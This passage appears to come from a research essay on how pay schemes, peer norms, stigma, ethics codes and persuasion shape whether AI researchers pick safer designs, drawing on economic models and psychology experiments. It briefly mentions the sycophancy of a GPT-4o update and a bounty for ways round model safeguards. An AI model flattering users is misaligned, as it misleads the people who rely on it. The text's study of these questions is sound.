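A simplified version fits the choice between designs. A researcher has 10 hours a week to divide between raising a model's benchmark score and looking for safety problems. The company can see the score but not the problems that remain. Let s be the hours spent on safety, which leaves 10 − s for capability. Each hour on capability earns the researcher a reward of p. The researcher also cares about safety, but each further hour on it seems less valuable than the last, so that s hours are worth 8s − s²/2 to him or her.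 The researcher then chooses s to maximise

p(10 − s) + 8s − s²/2

The derivative with respect to s is 8 − s − p, which is zero when s = 8 − p. Each extra unit of reward for capability therefore moves one hour away from safety. Suppose also that the finished system's value is the product of the hours spent on safety and the hours spent on capability, since a system must be both safe and capable to be of much use.

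| Reward for capability (p) | Hours on safety | Hours on capability | Value of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, some reward for capability improves the system, but raising the reward beyond p = 3 makes it worse. The pay scheme causes this decline, since the researcher cares just as much about safety in the last row as in the first. An observer who saw only the behaviour might mistake it for crowding out and try to fix it with an ethics course.

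The result depends on total working time being fixed at 10 hours. If researchers could work longer without tiring, a reward for capability might lead them to add hours instead of taking them from safety. The assumption is fairly realistic close to a launch, when everyone is already working as much as they can.

Several remedies follow from the model. If the company could pay q for each hour of safety work, the solution would become s = 8 + q − p, so only the difference between the two rewards would matter. In practice it can pay only for visible results, such as passing a test, and researchers may then neglect safety problems the test misses. A company can instead weaken the reward for capability, which was one of Holmström and Milgrom's main conclusions. They also suggested giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Many labs have separate safety teams, which protects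 safety work from the pull of benchmark scores but may also reinforce the belief, held by the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, that harm is another team's job.

### Promotions, papers and launch dates

In a real company, p includes everything a researcher gains from visible progress: bonuses, promotion, reputation and any rise in the value of company shares. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to quantify their work where metrics determined rewards. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although the interviews do not measure how much safety work the metrics displaced.

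Publication creates a similar imbalance. A better benchmark score is easy to present as a paper's main result, and Birhane and colleagues found that almost all of the influential papers they studied emphasised performance. Three weeks spent making a system easier to inspect may produce nothing publishable. A lab can reduce this imbalance by crediting such work internally, but a researcher who expects to change jobs will still care about what other employers can see.

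Deadlines make each hour spent on safety harder to spare. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, but it leaves less time to find problems that no automated test covers, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update released that month.

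### Bounties and safety-linked pay

Companies can also try to make safety work more visible and reward it. In *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues predict that rewards will increase AI developers' sense of competence and autonomy and that sanctions will reduce both. They also predict that developers with more intrinsic motivation will do more to explain and justify their decisions without being told to. They reviewed 24 studies of sanctions for AI, including fines, public criticism, apologies and compensation for victims. They chose the bug bounty, a payment to people who find and report flaws, as a promising reward.

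The 2024 paper announced an experiment to test these predictions, using scenarios with AI developers, but contains no results. One of the predictions is also hard to reconcile with the older evidence. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that tangible rewards reduced motivation when people knew about them in advance, and bounties fit that description. Nguyen and colleagues can reply that their prediction concerns rewards that developers do not experience as pressure. An experiment would have to find out whether developers experience bounties as pressure. Bo Cowgill and colleagues varied the incentives of about 400 AI engineers, but they measured bias in predictions, not motivation.

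Bounties for AI flaws already exist. Twitter held a competition in 2021 for people who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and in 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a general method of getting round its models' safeguards. Such schemes directly address the multitask problem by making part of safety countable. But they mostly pay outsiders to find flaws in a finished system, and they give the team no reason to choose B. Paying the team for each flaw would be risky, because a design with more flaws would earn its makers more. Money can also deter people who would have reported a problem out of duty. Atiq cites legal research which found that, in some cases, rewards for whistle-blowers lead to fewer reports.

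Performance reviews affect the people who make the design choices. The closest large precedent is Microsoft's response to serious security breaches. In 2024, it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals and made security a topic in every employee's review. Neither step was an experiment, so their effects are hard to isolate. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because attackers expose weak security sooner than users expose many kinds of AI harm.

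A lab that copied this approach would have to decide what the review should measure. A fixed list of tests is easy to check but also to game. Atiq argues that broad legal standards leave people more room to act on their own motives than precise rules do. The same may be true of a review that asks researchers which safer designs they considered and why they rejected them. A researcher could then get credit for three weeks spent on B even if the benchmark score fell. The reviewer would need enough technical knowledge to judge the answer and enough independence from the launch schedule to accept it.

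## Peer norms and stigma

A manager who uses performance reviews to encourage safer designs changes r, the formal reward in the inequality m + n + r > c. Researchers also care what their colleagues think of a three-week delay, and n represents that influence. Employers have less control over n because it depends on what researchers believe about one another. Some of those beliefs are wrong, and correcting them can change n even if nobody's own opinion of safer designs changes.

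### What colleagues do and what they approve of

A descriptive norm is a belief about what most members of one's group do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what they approve or disapprove of. The psychologist Robert Cialdini (2007) told members of the US Congress in *Testimony to the Subcommittee on Research and Science Education* that both are "remarkably powerful in directing human action". The two can conflict, as when most teams in a lab skip a full inspection before release but still respect a team that does one.

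A researcher who wants to fit in has different reasons to follow descriptive and injunctive norms. What other teams do is evidence of what is sensible. If nobody else has spent three weeks on an inspectable design, the benefit may be small or the work harder than it looks. A descriptive norm can therefore raise the researcher's estimate of c as well as lower n. The researcher follows an injunctive norm because of how colleagues will treat them afterwards.

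People tend not to notice how much their peers influence them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents' beliefs about what other people did predicted their behaviour better than the other beliefs in the survey, yet they rated other people's behaviour as the least important reason for their decisions. In a field experiment, messages about what other people did also changed behaviour more than messages giving other reasons to save energy. If AI researchers are similar, asking them whether they follow their colleagues will underestimate how much they do.

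### The household energy experiment

The same group of psychologists had already found that information about other people can backfire. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California. They then left a message on each door with the household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. On a random half of the messages, they drew a face by hand, happy if the household had used less than average and sad if it had used more. A week later they read the meters again.

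| Households | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use after (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

When shown only the average, heavy users cut their use by about 6% and light users increased theirs by about 9%, apparently because the light users learned that they were using less than normal. When the message included a happy face, the increase among light users was too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was much the same in the three weeks after a second message, although the fall among heavy users who saw only the average was no longer statistically significant.

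The experiment had no group without a message, which is a weakness. Households that use unusually much electricity in one fortnight tend to use less in the next, and unusually light users tend to use more, so some of both changes would have happened anyway. Comparing light users with and without the happy face avoids this problem. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between them was 0.65 kWh in the first week (standard error 0.45), which could easily be chance, and 0.88 kWh in the later period (standard error 0.43), which just passes the usual test of significance. The evidence that approval removes the rise in light users' consumption is therefore suggestive but not strong.

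Larger studies have found smaller effects. The economist Hunt Allcott (2011) analysed trials in which American utilities sent energy reports to households. The trials covered about 600,000 households, including control groups. The reports compared each household's energy use with its neighbours' and gave efficient households smiling faces. Average use fell by 2%. The heaviest tenth of users saved about 6%, and the lightest tenth hardly changed. The result for light users fits the idea that approval stops them from using more, but the trials didn't test this because the reports combined the comparison with the faces. Allcott later found, across 111 such trials, that results from the first ten sites had overstated the programme's effect elsewhere.

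Peer-norm campaigns have an even weaker record on student drinking. In a 2002 survey of 746 American colleges, nearly half had run campaigns telling students that their peers drank less than they thought. Schultz and colleagues noted that some of these campaigns had increased drinking. David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 trials with about 45,000 students for Cochrane in 2015 and concluded that the benefits were too small to matter in practice.

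### Publishing figures on how little safety work is done

Advocates of safer AI often publish figures showing how rare safety work is, hoping to shame people into doing more. Suppose a lab announces that its teams spend an average of 5% of their time inspecting models. A team that spends 2% then has a reason to do more, but a team that spends 12% learns that it does more than twice the average, which gives its lead an argument for cutting back. If every team moved the same fraction of the way toward the average, the total amount of inspection would not change.

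Cialdini and colleagues (2006) put up signs in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park to stop visitors from stealing fossilised wood. When a sign expressed regret that many past visitors had taken wood, visitors stole about 8% of the pieces the researchers had marked. When the sign simply asked people not to take any, they stole under 2%. Birhane and colleagues found that 98 of 100 influential papers did not mention possible negative effects. By the same logic, that finding may reassure an author who was planning to leave them out.

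A lab can avoid this by publishing the figures with evidence of what researchers approve of. For example, 68% of respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. The lab can also openly praise teams that do more than average. It is uncertain how much this would help. As Schultz and colleagues acknowledge, nearly everyone approves of saving electricity, and it also saves money. Design B, by contrast, costs money, and some colleagues may openly object to it.

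### When researchers misjudge one another

Norms depend on what people believe their peers think, and a whole group can be wrong about this. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately hold a view but wrongly think that the others do not. Each person then keeps quiet or goes along with the supposed majority, and everyone else takes this as further evidence that the majority exists.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to see whether they misjudged their colleagues' views. In May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The published results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers in the field's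 main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could in principle solve the main ethical challenges | 25% | 47% |
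| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
| It is unethical to build and release a system that is easy to misuse | 59% | 57% |

The result on benchmarks suggests that a researcher who expects colleagues to look down on B's slightly lower score may be overestimating how much they care about it. Suppose that m = 3 and c = 4, and that colleagues would approve of B enough to make n = 2. If the researcher wrongly believes that n is −1, the left side is 2 and the researcher chooses A. With a correct belief, it is 5 and the researcher chooses B. A colleague who criticises benchmarks in a survey may still complain when the team's own model scores lower.

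The size of the errors is also uncertain. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. People who have no idea are likely to pick the middle band, which pulls the average toward 50% and makes every large majority look underestimated. Respondents even underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many colleagues thought that NLP had been good for the world, which is hardly a view researchers are afraid to express. But guesses in the middle band can't explain all of the errors. Half of the respondents thought that most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track, while the average guess was 36%, which is further from 50% than the true figure.

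Some of the guesses may also have been wrong about the sample but right about the field. Respondents were 73% academics and disproportionately American, and Twitter was the most common way they had heard of the survey. Those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error. On several contested questions, including whether artificial general intelligence should be a priority for the field, respondents largely knew that opinion was divided.

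Later surveys have found smaller or less consistent errors, though on a different subject. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts guessed how their peers would answer a question about whether the public will come to believe in conscious AI. Experts on AI research and policy guessed 53.9% on average, while the actual median answer was 57.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers guessed that their colleagues would see a 44% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, but the colleagues' median answer was 25%. When asked instead in which year their colleagues would expect the chance to reach 50%, researchers on average guessed too late a year, so the direction of the error depended on the wording of the question.

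Safety specialists can misjudge one another too. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed roughly 125 people who work on AI alignment. Most did not see capabilities work and alignment work as mutually exclusive, but they predicted that their community would see them that way.

Correcting a false belief can change behaviour, at least where the belief was the main obstacle. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in a sample from Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling a random half of them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service by about 9 percentage points, and months later more of the informed men's wives had applied for jobs. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on design choices in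 an AI lab. It would be fairly cheap to ask researchers whether they would respect a team that delayed a launch to make a model easier to inspect, tell some teams the result, and compare what those teams build with what the others build.

In 2026, staff at frontier labs began to say in public what many had been saying privately. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026), first published in The New York Times, reports that an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the dangers of AI. An employee at the company wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said people had feared that others would see them as "too alarmist, too extreme". This resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that the people in the chats already knew that their colleagues agreed with them. They lacked open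 agreement, which a manager or a sceptical colleague could not dismiss as one person's anxiety.

A public list of signatories shows readers what others think, as a survey does, but it also lets each reader know that the others have seen it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand frontier lab employees. He said it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought.

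### Committed minorities

If most members of a group follow a convention because the others do, a few who refuse may be able to change it. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, lost money if they did not, and saw only their own partner's choice. Every group soon settled on a single name.

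The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and the convention survived. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched in every group. In one pair of trials, a single additional confederate was enough to change the convention.

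A quarter is enough even though nobody gains by switching until more than half of their partners use the new name. In the team's model, this is because people remember only their recent partners, about 12 of them in this experiment. If 25% of a large group use the new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that more than half of someone's last 12 partners used it. Over many rounds this happens to a few people, who switch and make others more likely to switch. At 15%, the chance is only about 0.07%, and the few people who switch go back to the old name before others follow.

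Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and their game differs from a design choice in an important way. One name is as good as another, so players had no reason to prefer the old one except that other people used it. Design B costs three weeks whatever colleagues do. To see the effect of this, let p be the share of colleagues who choose B and a the value of agreeing with all of them, so that n = a(2p − 1). With no formal reward, the researcher chooses B when

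m + a(2p − 1) > c, or p > 1/2 + (c − m)/(2a)

In the naming game, m and c are both zero, and the researcher switches when p is above one half. With m = 3, c = 5 and a = 4, p has to exceed three quarters. A researcher who estimated p from the last 12 colleagues would then need at least 10 of them to have chosen B. If 25% of colleagues choose B, the chance of that is about 1 in 26,000. If a is only 2, even unanimous support for B is not enough. A committed minority can still help by building tools that reduce c or by persuading people, which raises m. But it can't rely on conformity to get others to switch, and unlike the confederates, its members incur c each time they choose B.

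Another laboratory study, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, is closer to this situation because its participants had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would give up a harmful norm. Even when members chose the penalties themselves, many groups set them too high and kept the harmful norm. Helping participants reach a shared understanding of the benefits of change enabled most groups to abandon it. In an AI lab, this suggests that a minority should publicly explain B's benefits as well as build it.

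### Laws with little enforcement

A legislature can change what a whole group expects at once. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that laws make statements as well as imposing penalties, and that these statements can change the social meaning of an act. This would help explain why the dog laws in Baum's example need so little enforcement. A neighbour who complained might have seemed fussy before such a law, but afterwards was defending a public rule.

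Robert Cooter (2000) described this as a shift between two stable patterns of behaviour. An owner who leaves a mess faces disapproval if nearly everyone else cleans up, but has little to fear if hardly anyone does. By announcing an obligation to clean up, a legislature can lead people to expect that most others will, and this expectation helps to bring that pattern about. Cooter also thought that people who respect the law may come to adopt the obligation as their own value. In the inequality, the change in expectations raises n and the adoption of the value raises m, even if the fine hardly affects r.

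Eric Posner (2000) was more sceptical. He argued that people may pay taxes they could evade partly to show others that they are reliable partners. If the state then makes evasion nearly impossible, paying no longer reveals anything about a person's character, and this motive disappears. Likewise, a researcher who voluntarily chooses B shows colleagues a concern for safety. Once a law requires B, choosing it shows only that the researcher obeys the law. Such a law may still be a good idea, since it may bring everyone to B, but a weak one could remove some of the credit for B without ensuring that people choose it.

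These arguments are mainly theoretical, but there is some field evidence. Patricia Funk (2007) studied Swiss cantons that had fined non-voters a symbolic sum and found that turnout fell when they abolished the fines. In Haifa, by contrast, parents were late more often after a small fine for lateness was introduced. One possible reason for the difference is that voters already saw voting as a civic duty and took the fine as confirmation, whereas parents could see theirs as the price of a service.

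For an AI law to work in this way, researchers must also know what it requires of them personally, and colleagues must be able to see whether they comply, which is harder in a lab than on a pavement. A law that made teams record the alternatives they rejected would therefore give colleagues more to react to than a general duty to be safe. The law's effect also depends on the field's professional norms. If researchers regard a requirement as paperwork, as some may have regarded conference impact statements, its expressive effect could be close to zero.

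### Stigmatising a technology

Stigma is an extreme injunctive norm, in which people treat an act, a product or a whole profession as disgraceful. Advocates of stigma often have nuclear weapons in mind. Diplomats had long discussed these weapons as a matter of deterrence and the balance of power, which made them look like regrettable but respectable tools of policy. From about 2010, a group of governments and campaigners focused instead on what a nuclear explosion does to people and on the fact that no relief agency could cope with one. John Borrie (2014) described this as a humanitarian reframing and explained how it supported a ban even without the nuclear-armed states. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

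None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty or given up its arsenal. The states that accepted the ban mostly gave up nothing, because they had no nuclear weapons, so stigma worked where c in the inequality was already close to zero. Cluster bombs offer slightly better evidence about producers. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had never joined the 2008 treaty against them. But the company was also losing orders and having trouble getting approval for exports, so the effect of stigma is hard to separate from ordinary commercial reasons.

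In a 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied the idea to AI as a whole, predicting that job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence would provoke a moral backlash strong enough to delay artificial general intelligence. He expected researchers to leave once the public regarded their work as evil, investors to sell their shares for fear of association, and suppliers to refuse to deal with AI companies. He also thought governments would find it easier to agree on strict rules, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning after public revulsion. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially vulnerable to the backlash because they are used to high status and can easily find other well-paid technical work. He took no position in the essay on whether the backlash would be good.

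His argument is a forecast supported by analogies. It concerns the speed of the whole field and does not explain why a team would move from A to B. If the public despises everyone who builds AI, a researcher who chooses the safer design gets no credit for it, and n is the same for A and B. Baum had proposed a narrower stigma, against AI that is not beneficial, which would lower the standing of A and leave B respectable. AI researchers already make such distinctions, as they showed when they gave Zhang and colleagues very different answers about autonomous weapons and military logistics.

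### How the targets of stigma react

People who feel condemned often defend themselves instead of changing. June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez (2014) followed 476 inmates of an American jail and measured how prone they were to guilt, a bad feeling about something one has done, and to shame, a bad feeling about oneself. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release. Those more prone to shame tended to blame other people, which was associated with more reoffending, but among inmates who did not shift the blame, shame seemed to discourage reoffending. AI researchers are a very different population, and these are correlations. Still, the result is a reason to criticise the decision to release a system without its inspection rather than the character of the people who released it. Widder and Nafus's interviews showed that blame is easy to shift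 in AI development.

Outsiders may also condemn people who largely agree with them. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* compared 467 Irish farmers with 1,200 other residents. The farmers were worried about climate change and willing to act on it, but the other residents underestimated the farmers' concern. Campaigners who assume AI researchers don't care about safety could make the same mistake, and researchers who do care would have good reason to resent it.

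People under attack may also talk only to those who share their views. The clearest example from the labs is the worried staff, who faced the stigma of being seen as alarmists. The Irish Times reported that employees at several companies discussed their fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners. They may have done so partly to protect their jobs and their employers' secrets. But if stigma helped silence people who wanted more caution, it could also silence their opponents, who would then hear fewer objections to their own plans.

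Stigma against the whole profession would probably also drive out more of the researchers who care enough to choose B. Suppose four members of a ten-person team would choose B and six would choose A. Public condemnation leads three of the four to resign, because they take moral criticism seriously, but only one of the six. That leaves one supporter of B on a team of six, so the share falls from 40% to 17%. Miller himself observes that fields with a long history of stigma are full of people who self-selected for indifference to it. Companies can also pay people to put up with a bad reputation. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski (2018) found that chief executives in the tobacco, alcohol and gambling industries earn more than comparable executives elsewhere.

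## Persuasion, ethics codes and required reflection

Public condemnation can make AI researchers defensive. Advocates and employers can instead give them arguments for a safer design, show them a code of ethics, or make them write down whom a system might harm. These measures are meant mainly to increase m, the researcher's own concern, but they can also affect whether the researcher notices a problem. Even a researcher who cares a great deal about users will let design A go ahead if it never occurs to them that A could hurt anyone.

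### Messengers and framing

Baum recommended respected messengers and appealing framing. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, tested messages of this kind on about 1,000 American adults with management experience. The managers read case studies in which a company was considering an algorithm for hiring or lending, and learned that the algorithm's decisions differed by gender or race. Only some of them also learned that the company's existing process was even more unequal.

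In one study, some managers read an opinion article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. They recommended the algorithm 0.28 standard deviations less strongly than managers who read no article. Others read that a biased algorithm may still be better than biased people, and they recommended the algorithm 0.19 standard deviations more strongly. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity seems to explain much of the difference. The pessimistic article lowered recommendations even when the managers imagined that engineers had worked on the imbalance for another six months.

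In these cases, rejecting the algorithm meant keeping a more unequal process. A warning can therefore lead to a worse choice if it leaves out the alternative. An advocate of design B would probably do better to compare B's risks with A's than to argue that all large models are dangerous, because that argument also counts against B.

In the other study, the managers read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. One version came from a sociologist and used plain text. Another made the same points but came from a physicist, repeated them in mathematical notation and looked like a scientific paper. The scientific version raised recommendations by a further 0.27 standard deviations when the report was favourable and lowered them by a further 0.21 when it was critical. Because the notation and typesetting changed along with the expert's field, Cowgill and colleagues could not tell how much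 of the effect was due to the expert.

AI researchers may be harder to impress in this way. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research summaries, some of which contained a meaningless equation. The equation improved the ratings overall, but not among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Colleagues will presumably still listen more to a respected engineer who argues for B than to an outsider, but they will also check the argument.

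### Why researchers discount warnings

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to construct a justification that would persuade an impartial observer. But they search their memory and choose rules of inference in ways that favour the conclusion they want. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in this slanted way. Kunda thought that the need for a justification also limits it, because people can believe what they want only if they find enough support.

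In one of her earlier experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light consumers were about equally convinced.

A researcher who has spent a year on design A has a similar reason to doubt a warning about it. If a colleague objects that A is hard to inspect, the researcher can reply that earlier models were just as opaque and caused no serious trouble. That may be true, but the reasoning is motivated if the researcher would not have accepted equally weak evidence for B. Kunda's point about limits suggests that a warning should be as specific as possible, since a named test that A fails is harder to explain away than a general worry about opaque models. OpenAI's testers had no objection that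 specific to the GPT-4o update.

People can also discount a warning for good reasons. A researcher who knows a system well has evidence that the critic lacks, so should need more persuading. In the caffeine experiment, the men provided a comparison that helped rule out this explanation. A manager watching two engineers disagree has no such comparison and can't infer motivated reasoning just because one of them is unpersuaded.

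Expectations can distort how carefully people check their work even when they have no stake in the answer. Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. In a coding task, a simple mistake led some applicants to a result they would expect and others to a surprising one. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was surprising. By the same logic, a team that expects A to pass a safety evaluation will look harder for errors in the code if A fails than if it passes. A lab could reduce this bias by having someone check the evaluation code before anyone sees the score.

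### Confronting people with their own lapses

In another approach, the hypocrisy method, people publicly endorse a standard they already accept and then recall times when they broke it. The method comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to reduce it. Someone who has just told others to follow a standard can't easily reduce the discomfort by dropping the standard, so they may change their behaviour instead.

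Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992) tried this on 80 women leaving a university swimming pool in California, where water was scarce. Some signed a poster urging other people to take shorter showers. Some answered questions that reminded them of their own wasteful showers. Others did both or neither. An observer in the shower room then secretly timed their showers.

| What the swimmers did first | Average shower (seconds) |
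|---|---|
| Neither | 302 |
| Signed the poster | 248 |
| Recalled their own showers | 248 |
| Both | 221 |

Swimmers who did both took showers 27% shorter than those who did neither, while those who did only one did not differ reliably from those who did neither. But these results give little evidence that the contradiction itself has a special effect. Signing alone and recalling alone each went with showers about 54 seconds shorter, so if the two effects simply added up, doing both should have shortened showers by about 107 seconds, but the actual reduction was 81 seconds. With only 20 swimmers in each group, all of these figures are imprecise.

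A large replication has since weakened the evidence for the theory, although it used a different procedure. In a classic dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, those who feel they chose freely should change their opinion more, because they can't blame the experimenter for the conflict. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and found no significant difference between people given a lot of choice and people given little. People who wrote against their opinion did end up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote a neutral essay.

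The replication did not test the hypocrisy method, which may work for other reasons. For example, the questions may simply have reminded the swimmers to save water. In an AI company, a team could publicly commit to inspecting every model before release and then list the launches at which it had skipped the inspection. This would be easy to try, but it may not work as well, because three weeks of work is a much bigger sacrifice than a shorter shower. Sharing the lists between teams could also strengthen the descriptive norm of skipping inspections. The result for essays suggests another easy exercise, in which the main supporter of A has to write the best case for B.

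### Codes of ethics

Professional bodies publish codes of ethics partly to influence decisions of this kind. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for people who work in computing, adopted a code in 1972 and revised it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half learned that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 situations, and in each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

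The code made no statistically significant difference for students or professionals in any of the situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) were willing to write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%).

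This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. By a rough calculation, a comparison between groups of about 50 people would miss a true difference of 20 percentage points around half the time, and correcting for 11 tests makes a miss more likely. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of those who did not, but the difference was not significant after the correction. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text adds to a general appeal. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect.

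The questionnaire recorded only what respondents said they would do, and following the code required no sacrifice from them. A code would probably work better under those conditions than during a launch. But it can also help in ways the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as giving an employee a respectable reason to refuse an instruction.

Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of those 19 would have written the test-evading software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow such news may already have been more conscientious. Only one professional mentioned the scandal.

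### Reminders and technical guidance

Questionnaires don't show what engineers build. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematics test scores from the kind of information on a job application. Around 80% were taking a machine learning course and did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

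Some engineers received training data that represented the population well. The others received skewed data that over-represented people who fitted the stereotype about who is good at mathematics. An algorithm trained on such data can underestimate women's mathematical ability. Some engineers with skewed data also received a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. Others received both the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data, for example by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents.

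| Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Much less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Skewed | Reminder | More accurate, mainly because of lower variance |
| Skewed | Reminder and technical guidance | Less bias among engineers who understood the guidance, but worse algorithms overall than with the reminder alone |

The result for the reminder depends on the statistical meaning of two words. Bias is the average amount by which predictions are too high or too low, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Leaving aside what nobody could predict, the two combine as

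average squared error = bias² + variance

In a made-up example, engineers' predictions for a group of women are on average 10 points too low, with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder lowers the standard deviation to 14, the error falls to 10² + 14² = 296. The predictions are then more accurate, but still 10 points too low on average.

A plausible explanation is that engineers who had read the reminder tested their models more carefully and discarded erratic ones. This would reduce scatter in the predictions, but it wouldn't add the people missing from the data or show engineers how to compensate for their absence. The result supports the claim that reminders made the predictions more accurate. It doesn't support the broader claim, which Cowgill and two co-authors later made in a separate paper, that such reminders are among the most effective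 ways to get engineers to improve fairness.

Most engineers who received the technical guidance did not follow it. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), which registered the study's plans before the results were in, said that programmers might fail to understand new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. An engineer with a deadline may reasonably prefer a familiar method to one from a short paper, and a half-understood correction can make a model worse. The engineers who understood the guidance did reduce bias, but they may also have been better engineers, so it is unclear how much a better explanation would have helped the others.

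The low uptake is more striking because the engineers were rewarded for accuracy. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on it, and students were graded on it. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua also varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better. Because the test population was representative, correcting for the skewed data would have raised an engineer's own score. Design B instead lowers the benchmark score, so a lab that relies on optional guidance to promote it should expect even lower uptake.

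Better data did more than any of the advice. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more to the incentives. An extra hour of work presumably seemed more worthwhile when the data were good. Better data or tools can thus both lower c in the inequality and make a reward more effective. Engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased algorithms, and neither did women or members of minorities. The test is a disputed measure of attitudes, but the result is a reason to doubt that changing attitudes would have been enough. Most participants were near the start of their careers, and the task was a single assignment, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams that work on one model for months.

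### Impact statements at conferences

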